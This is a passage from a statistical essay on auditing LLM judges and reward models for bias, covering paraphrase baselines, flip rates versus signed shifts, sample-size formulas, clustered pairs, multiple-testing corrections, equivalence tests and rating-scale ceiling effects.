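Subtraction can also make a very noisy judge look stable. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges two wordings of the same instruction, each of them twice. When Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of summaries, its ratings always matched on identical prompts but matched only 66.8% of the time across wordings, a loss of 33.2 points. For one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreement was 63.0% on identical prompts and 62.8% across wordings. The loss was only 0.2 points, but this judge was already so inconsistent on identical prompts that rewording had little agreement left to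 reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret any result where a judge's answers to identical prompts match less than 90% of the time.

### A paraphrase of the same size

Even a perfectly repeatable grader may react to harmless changes in wording. Yang and colleagues measure this reaction with a paraphrase baseline. They calculate the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original while changing the same share. In one patient's message about arm pain, swapping the gender changed one token out of 58, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's share. If it failed, the researchers generally used the paraphrase that came closest to that share without exceeding it.

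The size of the paraphrase matters because larger rewordings flip more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B decided whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A one-word edit would therefore seem to have no effect when compared with a thorough rewrite, even if that word did affect the answers.

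Yang and colleagues first applied the method to 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender flipped 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Paraphrasing flipped 14.1%, a difference well within the range of chance. Without the paraphrase baseline, an auditor might have reported that gender changed one diagnosis in seven. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a statistically significant difference. The larger model did seem to respond to gender, but the excess over paraphrasing was only about a fifth of its raw flip rate.

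They then reanalyzed MedPerturb, a study that had reported that changes in gender and style influenced language models more than human experts. It used 100 patient descriptions and four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colorful language. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. Changes in the answers were measured in five ways, giving 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrases did. All 5 involved colorful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

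The same data show how much the choice of baseline matters. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the noise from repeated sampling, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop. Yang and colleagues also tried adding a fixed sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, much like the note about pasta in the CALM tests. Many of the style edits had larger effects than this sentence, but they typically changed more than half of the tokens, so the comparison was hardly fair.

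When a targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, GPT-5.2 produced a paraphrase of similar size in only 43 of 196 cases, and every other paraphrase was too small. This gave the targeted edits an advantage, which makes their failure to stand out more convincing and the 5 positive results slightly less convincing.

### Can the method find a real effect?

As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, at least 84 percentage points more than after paraphrasing. As a negative control, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. The larger model showed no significant effect, and the smaller one narrowly crossed the usual significance threshold on only one of five measures. These controls rule out gross failures, but they don't show whether the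 method can detect a subtle effect, because the effect of the gender swap was so large.

A study of occupations by Yang and colleagues is better evidence. Two Qwen3 models decided whether the person in each of 4,472 biographies was a professor or a nurse. The researchers swapped the gender in every biography and measured the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Compared with paraphrasing the biography, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, a difference far too consistent to be chance. If a model had been evenly split, this would have reduced the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. But the models were usually much more certain, so the share of answers that changed was less than one percentage point higher with the swap than with paraphrasing.

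### From medical questions to grading

Yang and colleagues tested systems that answer medical and social questions, not graders, and a 14% flip rate on medical questions does not predict the rate for an essay grader. The same logic applies to graders because the experiment has the same form: a system reads two texts, and someone attributes the difference in its output to one feature. If the system also reacts to harmless rewording, that difference needs to be compared with a baseline, which is how much the output changes after harmless rewording alone.

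Graders do react to rewording alone. In JudgeSense, rewording the instructions, not the answers, reduced agreement by 18.1 points for coherence ratings, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for preferences between answers, and 3.4 for relevance, after allowing for each judge's own inconsistency. In *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), paraphrasing both the questions and the answers reduced a reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of question. Repeated grading would probably not have revealed this, because a reward model that calculates a score directly normally gives the same text the same score every time.

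*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) applies a similar baseline to a judge of research proposals. The researchers planted a subtle defect in one field of a proposal, and also made a harmless "sham" edit to the same field in the same style. Their measure is

adjusted preference = P(original wins | defect) − P(original wins | sham)

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the original over the defective version, and the second is the share in which it picks the original over the harmless rewrite (the sham edit). For each of the three fields tested, the judge returned a tie in all 40 sham comparisons, so the correction was zero here.

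This design gives sensitivity pairs a baseline too, which guards against judges that penalize any edit. If a judge changes its verdict too often after harmless edits, Chen and colleagues report its sensitivity as uninterpretable, however high it is.

### Is the paraphrase test too strict?

A paraphrase may change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache arguably sounds a little worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably take that into account. If some flips after paraphrasing are justified by a change in meaning, the baseline is too high and could hide a real effect of gender.

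Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical description is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, and that imperfect paraphrases make their test conservative. They argue that a negative result should be read as a failure to distinguish the edit from paraphrasing, not as proof that the edit has no effect.

That is a good defense of their positive findings, since an effect that exceeds an inflated baseline is more credible. It is less reassuring when an audit is meant to show that a grader is unbiased, because poor paraphrases make a biased grader more likely to pass. A developer who wants a good result therefore has little reason to improve the paraphrases.

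Checking the paraphrases reduces the problem. Three people reviewed each of Weng and colleagues' rewordings, and all three had to agree that it preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, strictness and three other properties. About 97% of the rewordings passed the first time, and the researchers replaced the rest. Such checks cannot make the baseline perfect, because edits that change the same number of tokens can still differ in importance. For example, a word describing a symptom may matter more to a diagnosis than a pronoun does.

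### Changes with and without a direction

The flip rate is an unsigned measure, meaning that it counts changes in either direction. The net shift is signed, so changes in opposite directions cancel. In this invented example, a judge grades 1,000 answers before and after each kind of edit:

| Edit | Verdicts that improve | Verdicts that worsen | Flip rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14% | 0 points |
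| More confident tone | 90 | 50 | 14% | +4 points |

The net shift shows that confidence helps, but an auditor who compared only the flip rates would conclude that it had no more effect than rewording. Random reactions to wording inflate the flip rate, but given enough pairs, they average out of the net shift and the average treatment effect. For the same reason, the gender effect in the biographies was much clearer in the log-odds than in the flip rate.

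The distinction also affects how to read Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender are stated in the text. They compared 14 alternative profiles with that of a white 60-year-old man. In the larger Llama model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 profiles produced a significantly larger change than the paraphrases did.

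All five measures in that test were blind to whether answers moved toward "yes" or "no", whereas the average of 1.00 is signed. The result therefore shows that the answers did not move detectably further than under paraphrasing, but they may still have moved more consistently in one direction. Subtracting the average shift after paraphrasing from the average shift after the change of profile would be a more direct test of discrimination. (The original DiscrimEval study reported discrimination in a different model, Claude 2.0, and Yang and colleagues do not claim to contradict it.)

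A signed measure does not remove side effects that usually shift grades in the same direction, such as GPT-4o's tendency to correct typing errors. Even apparently neutral additions can shift grades in one direction. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers to the safety policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe".

Paraphrases can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues repeated the Q-Pain study, in which the 2019 model GPT-2 Large decided whether to treat patients' pain. Five of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender showed significant differences in the average probability of refusing treatment. But paraphrasing also shifted the average in all 28 cases, at a looser threshold for significance. Purely random reactions would rarely do that. These results alone do not rule out racial bias, since race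 and rewording could both have an effect. In a separate test that subtracted the shift after paraphrasing, the difference between Asian and white men was close to zero.

### Paraphrasing and double rewriting compared

The paraphrase baseline and RATE, the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, correct for different things. Suppose the feature's true effect on the score is τ, the average effect of the targeted edit's side effects is b, and the average effect of a paraphrase is p. Subtracting the paraphrase's mean change from the targeted edit's mean change gives

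τ + b − p

As the previous section showed, RATE gives τ + b₁ − b₀ if the reward is additive. Here b₁ is the average reward from off-target properties after rewriting toward the feature, and b₀ is the same average after rewriting away from it.

If one language model writes both the targeted edit and the paraphrase, and polishes them equally, b and p are equal and the error disappears. RATE removes the same error if the model polishes equally in both directions. But if a fixed rule makes the targeted edit and a language model writes the paraphrase, only the paraphrase is polished, so subtracting its effect adds an error to an estimate that had none.

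The occupation study had a further safeguard because half of the biographies changed from male to female and the other half from female to male. A side effect that favored "professor" equally in both directions would cancel in the estimate of gender's effect, much as RATE's errors can cancel across its two groups of answers.

Neither method removes a side effect that occurs in only one direction of the edit. For example, a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning adds no facts, so subtracting its effect on the score leaves the effect of the added facts in the estimate. RATE can leave it in too.

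The paraphrase baseline is more useful when a feature raises grades on some questions and lowers them on others, because these effects can cancel and bring RATE's overall average close to zero. The flip rate would still exceed the baseline if the effects were large enough. But excess flips do not show whether the feature raises or lowers the grade, so an auditor also needs a signed estimate.

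## How many pairs does an audit need?

An audit with too few pairs will often miss a real bias, and when it finds one, will usually overestimate its size. The number of pairs needed depends mainly on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect and how much the effect varies from one pair to the next. A hundred pairs may be enough to detect a large effect on a numerical score, while a small effect on yes-or-no verdicts can take thousands.

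### Why pairing raises power

Differences in quality between answers usually affect grades far more than an edit does. Suppose a grader's scores have a standard deviation of two points across answers. An auditor who compares confident answers with a separate group of cautious ones has to detect the effect of confidence amid that variation. If the auditor instead makes a confident and a cautious version of each answer, both versions share most of the original's quality, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that shared quality.

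Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the general formula for the difference between two scores, A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how closely the scores rise and fall together. For two unrelated answers it is zero, so the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 = 8. For two versions of one answer whose scores have a correlation of 0.955, the covariance is 3.82, so the variance of the difference is 8 − 2 × 3.82 = 0.36. To detect an effect of 0.1 points, the auditor would have to grade about 12,600 texts in separate groups, but 566 texts if they were in pairs (283 pairs).

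Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain from pairing on real data from language models answering benchmark questions. Across 40 comparisons of two models on the same questions, the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes pairing.) Two versions of one answer are usually more alike than two models' answers, so an audit should gain more from pairing.

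An auditor can lose the precision gained from pairing by analyzing the two versions as separate groups. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, edited features of job, loan and university applications and had seven language models accept or reject both versions. A sentence about the applicant's religion changed one model's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. According to their paired test, a difference this large would almost never occur by chance if religion had no effect (the p-value was below one in a million). That result implies a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 ± 1.5 points. They reported ± 3.3 points, largely because they calculated the interval with a method for two separate groups. Of the 52 biases they detected with the paired test, 17 have reported intervals that include zero.

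Pairing removes only what the two gradings have in common. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared judges with newer models from the same provider, and in all five cases switching models shifted the marks for the same essays, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If an auditor graded all the originals before such an update and all the edited versions after it, the shift caused by the update would look like an effect of the feature.

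### The basic formula

Let s be the standard deviation of the paired differences and d the effect the auditor wants to detect. The average of n independent differences has a standard error of s/√n, which is the typical distance between that average and the true effect.

By convention, an effect is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, because half of the estimates would fall short of it. For an 80% chance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, since 80% of estimates are no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. So the auditor needs

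d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n

and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 s²/d²

With s² = 0.36 and d = 0.1 points, the audit needs 7.85 × 0.36 / 0.01 = 283 pairs. Halving the effect to 0.05 points quadruples the number, to about 1,130.

If the number of pairs is already fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the audit would usually find. With 100 pairs and the same s, it is 2.80 × 0.6/10, or about 0.17 points. A true effect of 0.1 points would reach significance in only 38% of such audits. An estimate must be at least 0.118 points to be significant, so every audit that found this effect would overstate it.

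*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, used 100 pairs, enough to reliably detect effects of 0.28 standard deviations or larger. Changing a simulated person's education had an effect of 0.59, but changing gender had an effect of only 0.12. Detecting the gender effect reliably would take about 545 pairs, even for a single test.

The auditor has to estimate s, usually from a small pilot, and the estimate is imprecise. If 30 pairs give an s² of 0.36, the true value could plausibly be between 0.23 and 0.65, so the audit could need between about 180 and 510 pairs. The pilot should also measure the same quantity as the audit. For example, if the auditor will subtract a paraphrase baseline from the average change in score, the original's score cancels out, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the edited answer's score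 and the paraphrase's score.

Standard calculators can also lead to audits with too few pairs. Kotawala found that three common tools and formulas give the sample size for each of two separate groups. If users then multiply that figure by one minus the correlation to correct for pairing, they get only about half the number they need (515 instead of 1,028 in Kotawala's example).

### Is it better to add pairs or repeat calls?

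The variance s² has two sources: the feature's effect varies from answer to answer (item variance), and an LLM judge's scores vary from call to call (call variance). If the auditor grades each version K times and averages the scores, then

s² = item variance + 2 × call variance / K

The factor of 2 is there because both versions have call noise. With an item variance of 0.16 and a call variance of 0.10, one call per version gives 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36, the value used above. Five calls per version reduce s² to 0.20 and the requirement to 157 pairs. Even unlimited calls can't reduce the requirement below 126 pairs, because the item variance remains.

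Item variance is real variation in the feature's effect from one answer to another, not measurement error. If the average effect is 0.1 points and its standard deviation across answers is 0.4, the edit will lower the grade of roughly 40% of answers, assuming a normal distribution. Calling the grader again on the same answers measures the effect on each one more precisely, but an audit needs new answers to check whether the sample was typical.

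Grading each version several times reduces the number of pairs an audit needs but increases the total number of calls. With one call per version, the audit needs 283 pairs and 566 calls. With five, it needs 157 pairs and 1,570 calls. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of making and checking a pair, especially if people have to read it. If a pair costs 40 times as much as a call, five calls per version is the cheapest choice with these variances, and it costs about a third less than one call per version. If pairs cost almost nothing, the auditor should make more of them and grade each version once. Most reward models give the same score every time, so repeating their calls doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed.

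Miller advises against setting the judge's temperature to zero unless the auditor wants to study the judge at that setting. Suppose a judge's probabilities of passing different answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item variance of its verdicts is 1/12 and the call variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of zero, the judge passes every answer whose probability of passing was above one half and fails the rest. The call variance disappears, but the item variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated calls can no longer reduce it.

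Averaging also doesn't remove consistent errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one or two calls were enough to make a judge's essay marks highly reproducible. But even with three calls, the judges were less accurate than a second trained human on three of the four sets of English essays.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

When a grader only passes or fails an answer, each pair has three possible results: the verdict moves toward the feature (+1), moves away from it (−1), or stays the same (0). Suppose 12% of verdicts move toward the feature and 8% move away. The flip rate is then 20% and the net shift is 4 percentage points.

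McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, ignores the pairs whose verdicts stay the same. If the feature has no average effect, the remaining verdicts should be as likely to move in one direction as in the other, like the tosses of a fair coin. With b verdicts moving toward the feature and c moving away, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In 1,000 pairs with 120 moves toward the feature and 80 away, it is 1,600/200 = 8, which is clearly significant. In 100 pairs with the same percentages, the counts are 12 and 8, and the statistic is 0.8. Nobody would suspect a coin that landed heads 12 times in 20.

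The sample-size formula works here as well. The variance of the differences is the flip rate minus the square of the net shift, or 0.20 − 0.0016. The second term is small enough to ignore, so

n ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / (net shift)² = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.04²

which is about 980 pairs. An auditor with only 100 pairs would have roughly a 15% chance of detecting this effect.

Verdict changes caused by noise or harmless rewording therefore increase the number of pairs an audit needs, even though they cancel in the net shift. If the flip rate were 8% and the net shift still 4 points, about 390 pairs would be enough. It is better to measure the flip rate in a pilot than to assume that the two sets of verdicts are independent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after compression, found that the sample sizes from these two approaches differed by a factor of 2.3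 to 14.7.

In some audits, the judge chooses directly between the two versions, and the result is the share of pairs in which it picks the one with the feature. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 10 percentage points, so a judge that chose the confident version 58 times might have no preference. Detecting a true preference of 55% would take about 785 pairs.

A result can be statistically significant even when the sample is too small to detect the effect reliably. In Kotawala's example, two language models differed by 0.46 points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. The usual form of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the 0.05 threshold, while an exact form gave 0.054. The benchmark would have needed about twice as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

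### Why probabilities reveal more than flips

A verdict doesn't show how close the grader was to giving the opposite one. If an edit lowers the probability of a pass from 95% to 85%, the most likely verdict is still a pass, and the change usually won't show up in the flip rate. Numerical marks have the same problem. A judge might give a 7 with 60% probability and an 8 with 40%, for an expected mark of 7.4. If an edit changes these probabilities to 52% and 48%, the expected mark rises to 7.48, but the most likely mark is still 7.

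Yang and colleagues used simulations to compare the two kinds of measure. They started with the Llama models' log-odds on yes-or-no questions about 100 patients. They added random noise to imitate harmless rewording, and the same noise plus a further random change to imitate a targeted edit. They then ran 1,000 simulated audits for each combination of settings and counted how often each measure detected the further change.

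In one typical setting, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Kullback–Leibler divergence, two measures of the distance between probability distributions, detected moderate effects almost every time. The flip rate detected them about 5% of the time, the rate Yang and colleagues would expect from false alarms alone. On a question that one model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 patients, two measures of agreement between verdicts never detected any effect.

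Part of this gap comes from the simulation's design. The simulated edit pushed answers in random directions, so it could not show how well a signed measure detects a consistent push. The simulation also drew a random verdict for each answer, which added call noise to the flip rate but not to the probability measures. Repeated calls would have removed some of that noise.

Real data show the same pattern. In a smaller, separate set of 1,724 biographies from the professor-or-nurse study, swapping gender did not produce significantly more flips than paraphrasing in the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.093). The Jensen–Shannon divergence (p = 0.00002) and the average change in log-odds both detected the difference easily.

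Many auditors cannot use these measures. Yang and colleagues note that some commercial models, including Claude, do not give users the probabilities, and that next-token probabilities have little meaning when the output is open-ended text. A judge that reasons before its verdict presents a similar problem, because the final probability of "pass" depends on the reasoning it happened to write. In such cases, Miller recommends averaging repeated calls. The share of passes in ten calls is a rough estimate of the probability. Auditors of reward models do not have this problem because the score is already a continuous number.

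### Several pairs from one answer

The formulas so far assume that the pairs are independent, but auditors often make several pairs from one source answer, for example by rewriting it in five confident styles. If that answer's score is unusually sensitive to tone, all five pairs will probably show a large effect, and the auditor learns less than they would from five pairs made from different answers.

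The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per source answer and ρ is the correlation between the paired differences within a source. With five pairs per source and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the audit needs 849 pairs from 170 source answers, instead of 283 pairs. If ρ were 1, extra pairs from the same source would add no information, and the audit would need 283 source answers.

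In practice, pairs from the same task can be highly correlated. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested AI code editing with 13 replicates of each of 36 tasks, and its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. The 468 pairs were therefore equivalent to about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome.

Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. Kotawala reanalyzed a benchmark with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. For one pair of models, the correlation within subjects was 0.036, but it raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. An audit that takes thousands of answers from a handful of topics has the same problem.

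Treating pairs from the same source answer as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. On one reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored this grouping. An audit can avoid the problem by using the source answer as the unit of analysis, for example by averaging the differences within each source before calculating the standard error.

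### Many features at once

An audit of 20 features that have no effect will produce one false alarm on average if it tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 features would have to reach 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it raises the requirement in the running example from 283 pairs to 538 for each feature. The number of pairs needed grows slowly after that. Kotawala calculates that 40 tests need about 2.11 times as many pairs as one.

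Other corrections are less strict. Suppose ten features give p-values of 0.001, 0.0053, 0.012 and 0.030, and the other six are above 0.1. Bonferroni compares each one with 0.005 and accepts only the first. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It accepts two features and gives the same protection as Bonferroni against any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts three, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects instead of the chance of having any. That is suitable for choosing features to test again, but a claim that a grader has a specific bias needs stronger protection.

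Arcuschin and colleagues show what a broad search requires. They had a language model propose features, tested between 30 and 190 of them for each model, and applied the Bonferroni correction. They give the minimum detectable net shift, in percentage points, when 20% of verdicts flip:

| Pairs | One test at the 5% level | Many tests, each at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
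| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The detected biases averaged 3.4 points, so an audit with a few hundred pairs would have missed most of them. Some effects smaller than those in the table were detectable because the tests used up to 2,500 pairs and often produced fewer flips.

Bonferroni can be too strict when the tests overlap, such as when many of them use the same answers. A permutation test accounts for this overlap. The auditor shuffles the labels many times, records the largest difference in each shuffle, and sets a threshold that these maximums rarely exceed. *LLM Judges as Raters* used this method to test whether correcting for harshness changed which of two judges agreed better with people. The largest reversal among 66 pairs of judges was 0.029, far below the threshold of 0.107.

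### Fixing the plan in advance

These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. An auditor who tries three versions of an edit, two measures and several subgroups, then reports only the one significant result, has run many tests but appears to have run one. Pre-registration prevents this because the auditor records the features, the main measure, the number of pairs and the exclusion rules before anyone sees the results.

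*LLM Judges as Raters* froze its hypotheses before the main data collection and reported two that failed as prominently as those that succeeded. Not every pre-registered test was a good one, though. The planned comparison suggested that LLM judges let a general impression affect their marks for separate skills at least as much as trained people do. A fairer comparison, which used the same essays and marking scheme for both, found no credible evidence that the judges were worse.

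The plan should also state when data collection will stop. If an auditor checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this with a rule from clinical trials that allows very little risk of a false alarm at early checks. For a single test at the 5% level, the rule permits a risk of about 0.01% in the first quarter of the data and 0.6% by halfway. They also dropped features that had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the cost. Kotawala found that allowing the audit to stop at any moment, without planned checkpoints, roughly doubles the number of questions required.

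### Planted effects

A power calculation depends on assumptions about the data, and the analysis may contain a mistake. An auditor can check both by planting an effect of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. For example, the auditor can take scores from pairs that differ in nothing important, add 0.1 points to one version in every pair, and run the usual analysis.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether their analysis could recover planted disparities in an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. In the triage rankings, they recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They recovered 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the analysis was sound on average but could not distinguish an effect that small from zero.

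Planting effects of several sizes is more informative than planting one large effect, which almost any method would find. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) reports the share of planted effects that its method found at each size. For planted effects about as large as the main effects it reports from real data, that share ranged from about half to nearly all, so the method may have missed other real effects of similar size. A rival method found more of the planted effects in some conditions but also raised far more false alarms. A high detection rate therefore means little unless the auditor also checks for false alarms by running the method on data with nothing planted.

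Adding numbers to the scores tests only the analysis. It doesn't test whether the edits changed the intended feature or whether the rewriting model also corrected typos. To test the edits too, an auditor could plant the bias in the grader, for instance by instructing it to add a point for confident answers, and then run the whole audit on it.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Developers cannot use a non-significant result to claim that their grader does not respond to length or tone, because a small or noisy audit can produce one even when the bias is large. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* makes the same point about claims that compression does no harm, noting that non-significant results often reflect only a lack of precision.

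An equivalence test can support the claim that a perturbation's effect on grades is too small to matter. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect above the margin, and a second checks whether they rule out an effect below the negative of the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the effect lies between those two limits. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them.

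Suppose the margin is 0.1 points, s is 0.6 and the estimated effect is 0.02. With 100 pairs, the 90% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12. The audit is inconclusive because the effect is neither significant nor shown to be equivalent to zero. With 400 pairs, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, which supports equivalence. An effect can also be both significant and negligible. With 2,500 pairs and an estimate of 0.04, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.06, so the effect is almost certainly real but within the margin.

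If the true effect is exactly zero, the number of pairs for 80% power is

n = 8.56 s²/margin²

which gives 309 pairs in this example. A true effect of 0.05 points, halfway to the margin, raises the number to about 890. For yes-or-no verdicts with a flip rate of 20%, a margin of 4 points needs about 1,070 pairs and a margin of 2 points about 4,300, even with no true effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of job applicants show how more data can make an inconclusive result useful. Their first sample found no significant disadvantage for Black-sounding names, but it could rule out only a disadvantage larger than 0.174 rank positions. That was above their margin of 0.067, which they had taken from the largest ranking effect in an earlier study. After adding 12,000 ranked applications, they could rule out a disadvantage larger than 0.052, which is below the margin. They disclose that they decided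 to collect more data after seeing the first estimate. Their lending and triage rankings also showed no significant effect, but those samples were too small to rule out an effect as large as the margin.

An auditor has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because afterward they can always find one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would pass, but treats it only as a limit on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence. One of these limits was 0.427, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

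Equivalence tests can also check the pairs themselves. For its audit of judges, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had three people rate whether the two versions in each pair were equally good, with 3 meaning equal on a five-point scale. Over 250 pairs, all eight average ratings were within 0.06 of 3 and passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30. This is much better evidence of equal quality than a failure to find a difference. It still allows small differences in quality, so it would not justify calling a very small change in the judge's scores a bias.

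### One model for several questions

An auditor with several graders, features and source answers could run a separate test for each combination. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose a single regression instead. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each verdict as the combined result of the grader, the model that wrote the answer, the question and features such as length. When graders choose between two answers, their equation for length bias is

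logit(p) = β₀ + β₁(models) + β₂(grader) + β₃(grader) × length difference

where p is the probability that the grader picks the first answer, and logit(p) is its log-odds. The term β₁ allows for the quality of the two models that wrote the answers, and β₂ for a grader's tendency to pick whichever model comes first in the comparison. The term β₃ is each grader's preference for length. For marks out of ten, they use a version that does not assume that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 9 to 10.

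The regression is Bayesian, so it produces a range of probable values for each effect. It also assumes that the graders' length preferences come from a common distribution. This pulls extreme estimates based on few verdicts toward the average, which helps prevent false alarms when there are many graders. An auditor could add a similar term for each source answer to account for several pairs coming from the same source.

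An audit that uses this method still needs edited pairs. If the longer answers are also better in ways that β₁ does not capture, the regression will attribute the difference to length, just as a comparison of existing grades would. When the regression is fitted to edited pairs, β₃ measures the effect of the edit. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework only on simulated data, so its performance on real graders is still unknown.

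Their version of an equivalence test uses a "region of practical equivalence" around zero. An effect counts as negligible if its whole range of probable values falls inside that region. They mention a common default of ±0.1 standard deviations, or about ±0.18 in log-odds. A shift of 0.18 raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 54.5%, which is more than the average bias that Arcuschin and colleagues detected. An auditor who used the default could therefore dismiss an effect that changes 45 decisions in every thousand.

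## Can the rating scale or question format create an effect?

A rating scale can create an effect that a larger sample would estimate more precisely but not remove. Suppose an edit raises a grader's underlying opinion of every answer by 0.5 points on a five-point scale. An answer worth 3.0 rises to 3.5. An answer worth 4.8 would rise to 5.3, but the highest mark is 5, so its recorded gain is only 0.2. If the weaker answers came from one company's model and the stronger ones from another's, the grader would seem to reward the edit more in the first company's answers, even though the gap comes entirely from the scale's upper limit.

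### Ceilings and floors

The auditor in this example has calculated a difference-in-differences, which is the change in one group minus the change in another:

DiD = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀) = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

Here A and B are the average marks of the two groups, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the edit. The true value is zero.

For a small effect τ, each group's recorded gain is roughly τ multiplied by the share of its answers that are below the ceiling. If c is the share at the ceiling, then

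DiD ≈ τ × (c_B − c_A)

With 10% of group A and 40% of group B at the ceiling, an edit worth 0.1 points appears to be worth 0.09 in group A and 0.06 in group B. The ceiling can also hide real favoritism. If the grader had added 0.8 points to the answer worth 4.8, the recorded gain would still have been 0.2, and the grader would have seemed to favor the wrong group.

A ceiling on the rating scale can shrink an effect in a single invariance pair but cannot create one, because two versions with the same underlying quality get the same mark wherever the ceiling is. False effects arise when an auditor compares effect sizes between groups that start at different levels.

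Ceilings matter in practice because LLM judges tend to give high marks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that the judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale and often tie.

A judge can also create a floor by rarely giving the lowest score. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, measures effects by comparing scores in a test condition with scores in a control condition. The second of its two judges rarely gave a 0, so the average control score was 1.207 with that judge, compared with 0.289 with the first. Only 1 of 24 effects was negative with the first judge, but 8 were negative with the second, including every effect for the two Claude models, whose control scores had been the lowest. The two judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so *CoMPASS* relies on the ranking and treats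 the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

### Self-preference on a rating scale

Researchers often use difference-in-differences to measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers or those of related models. A plain comparison of marks would not work, because the judge's own answers may really be better. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, therefore subtracts the opinion of the other judges:

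self-preference = (own mark − mark for others) − (peers' mark for this model − peers' mark for others)

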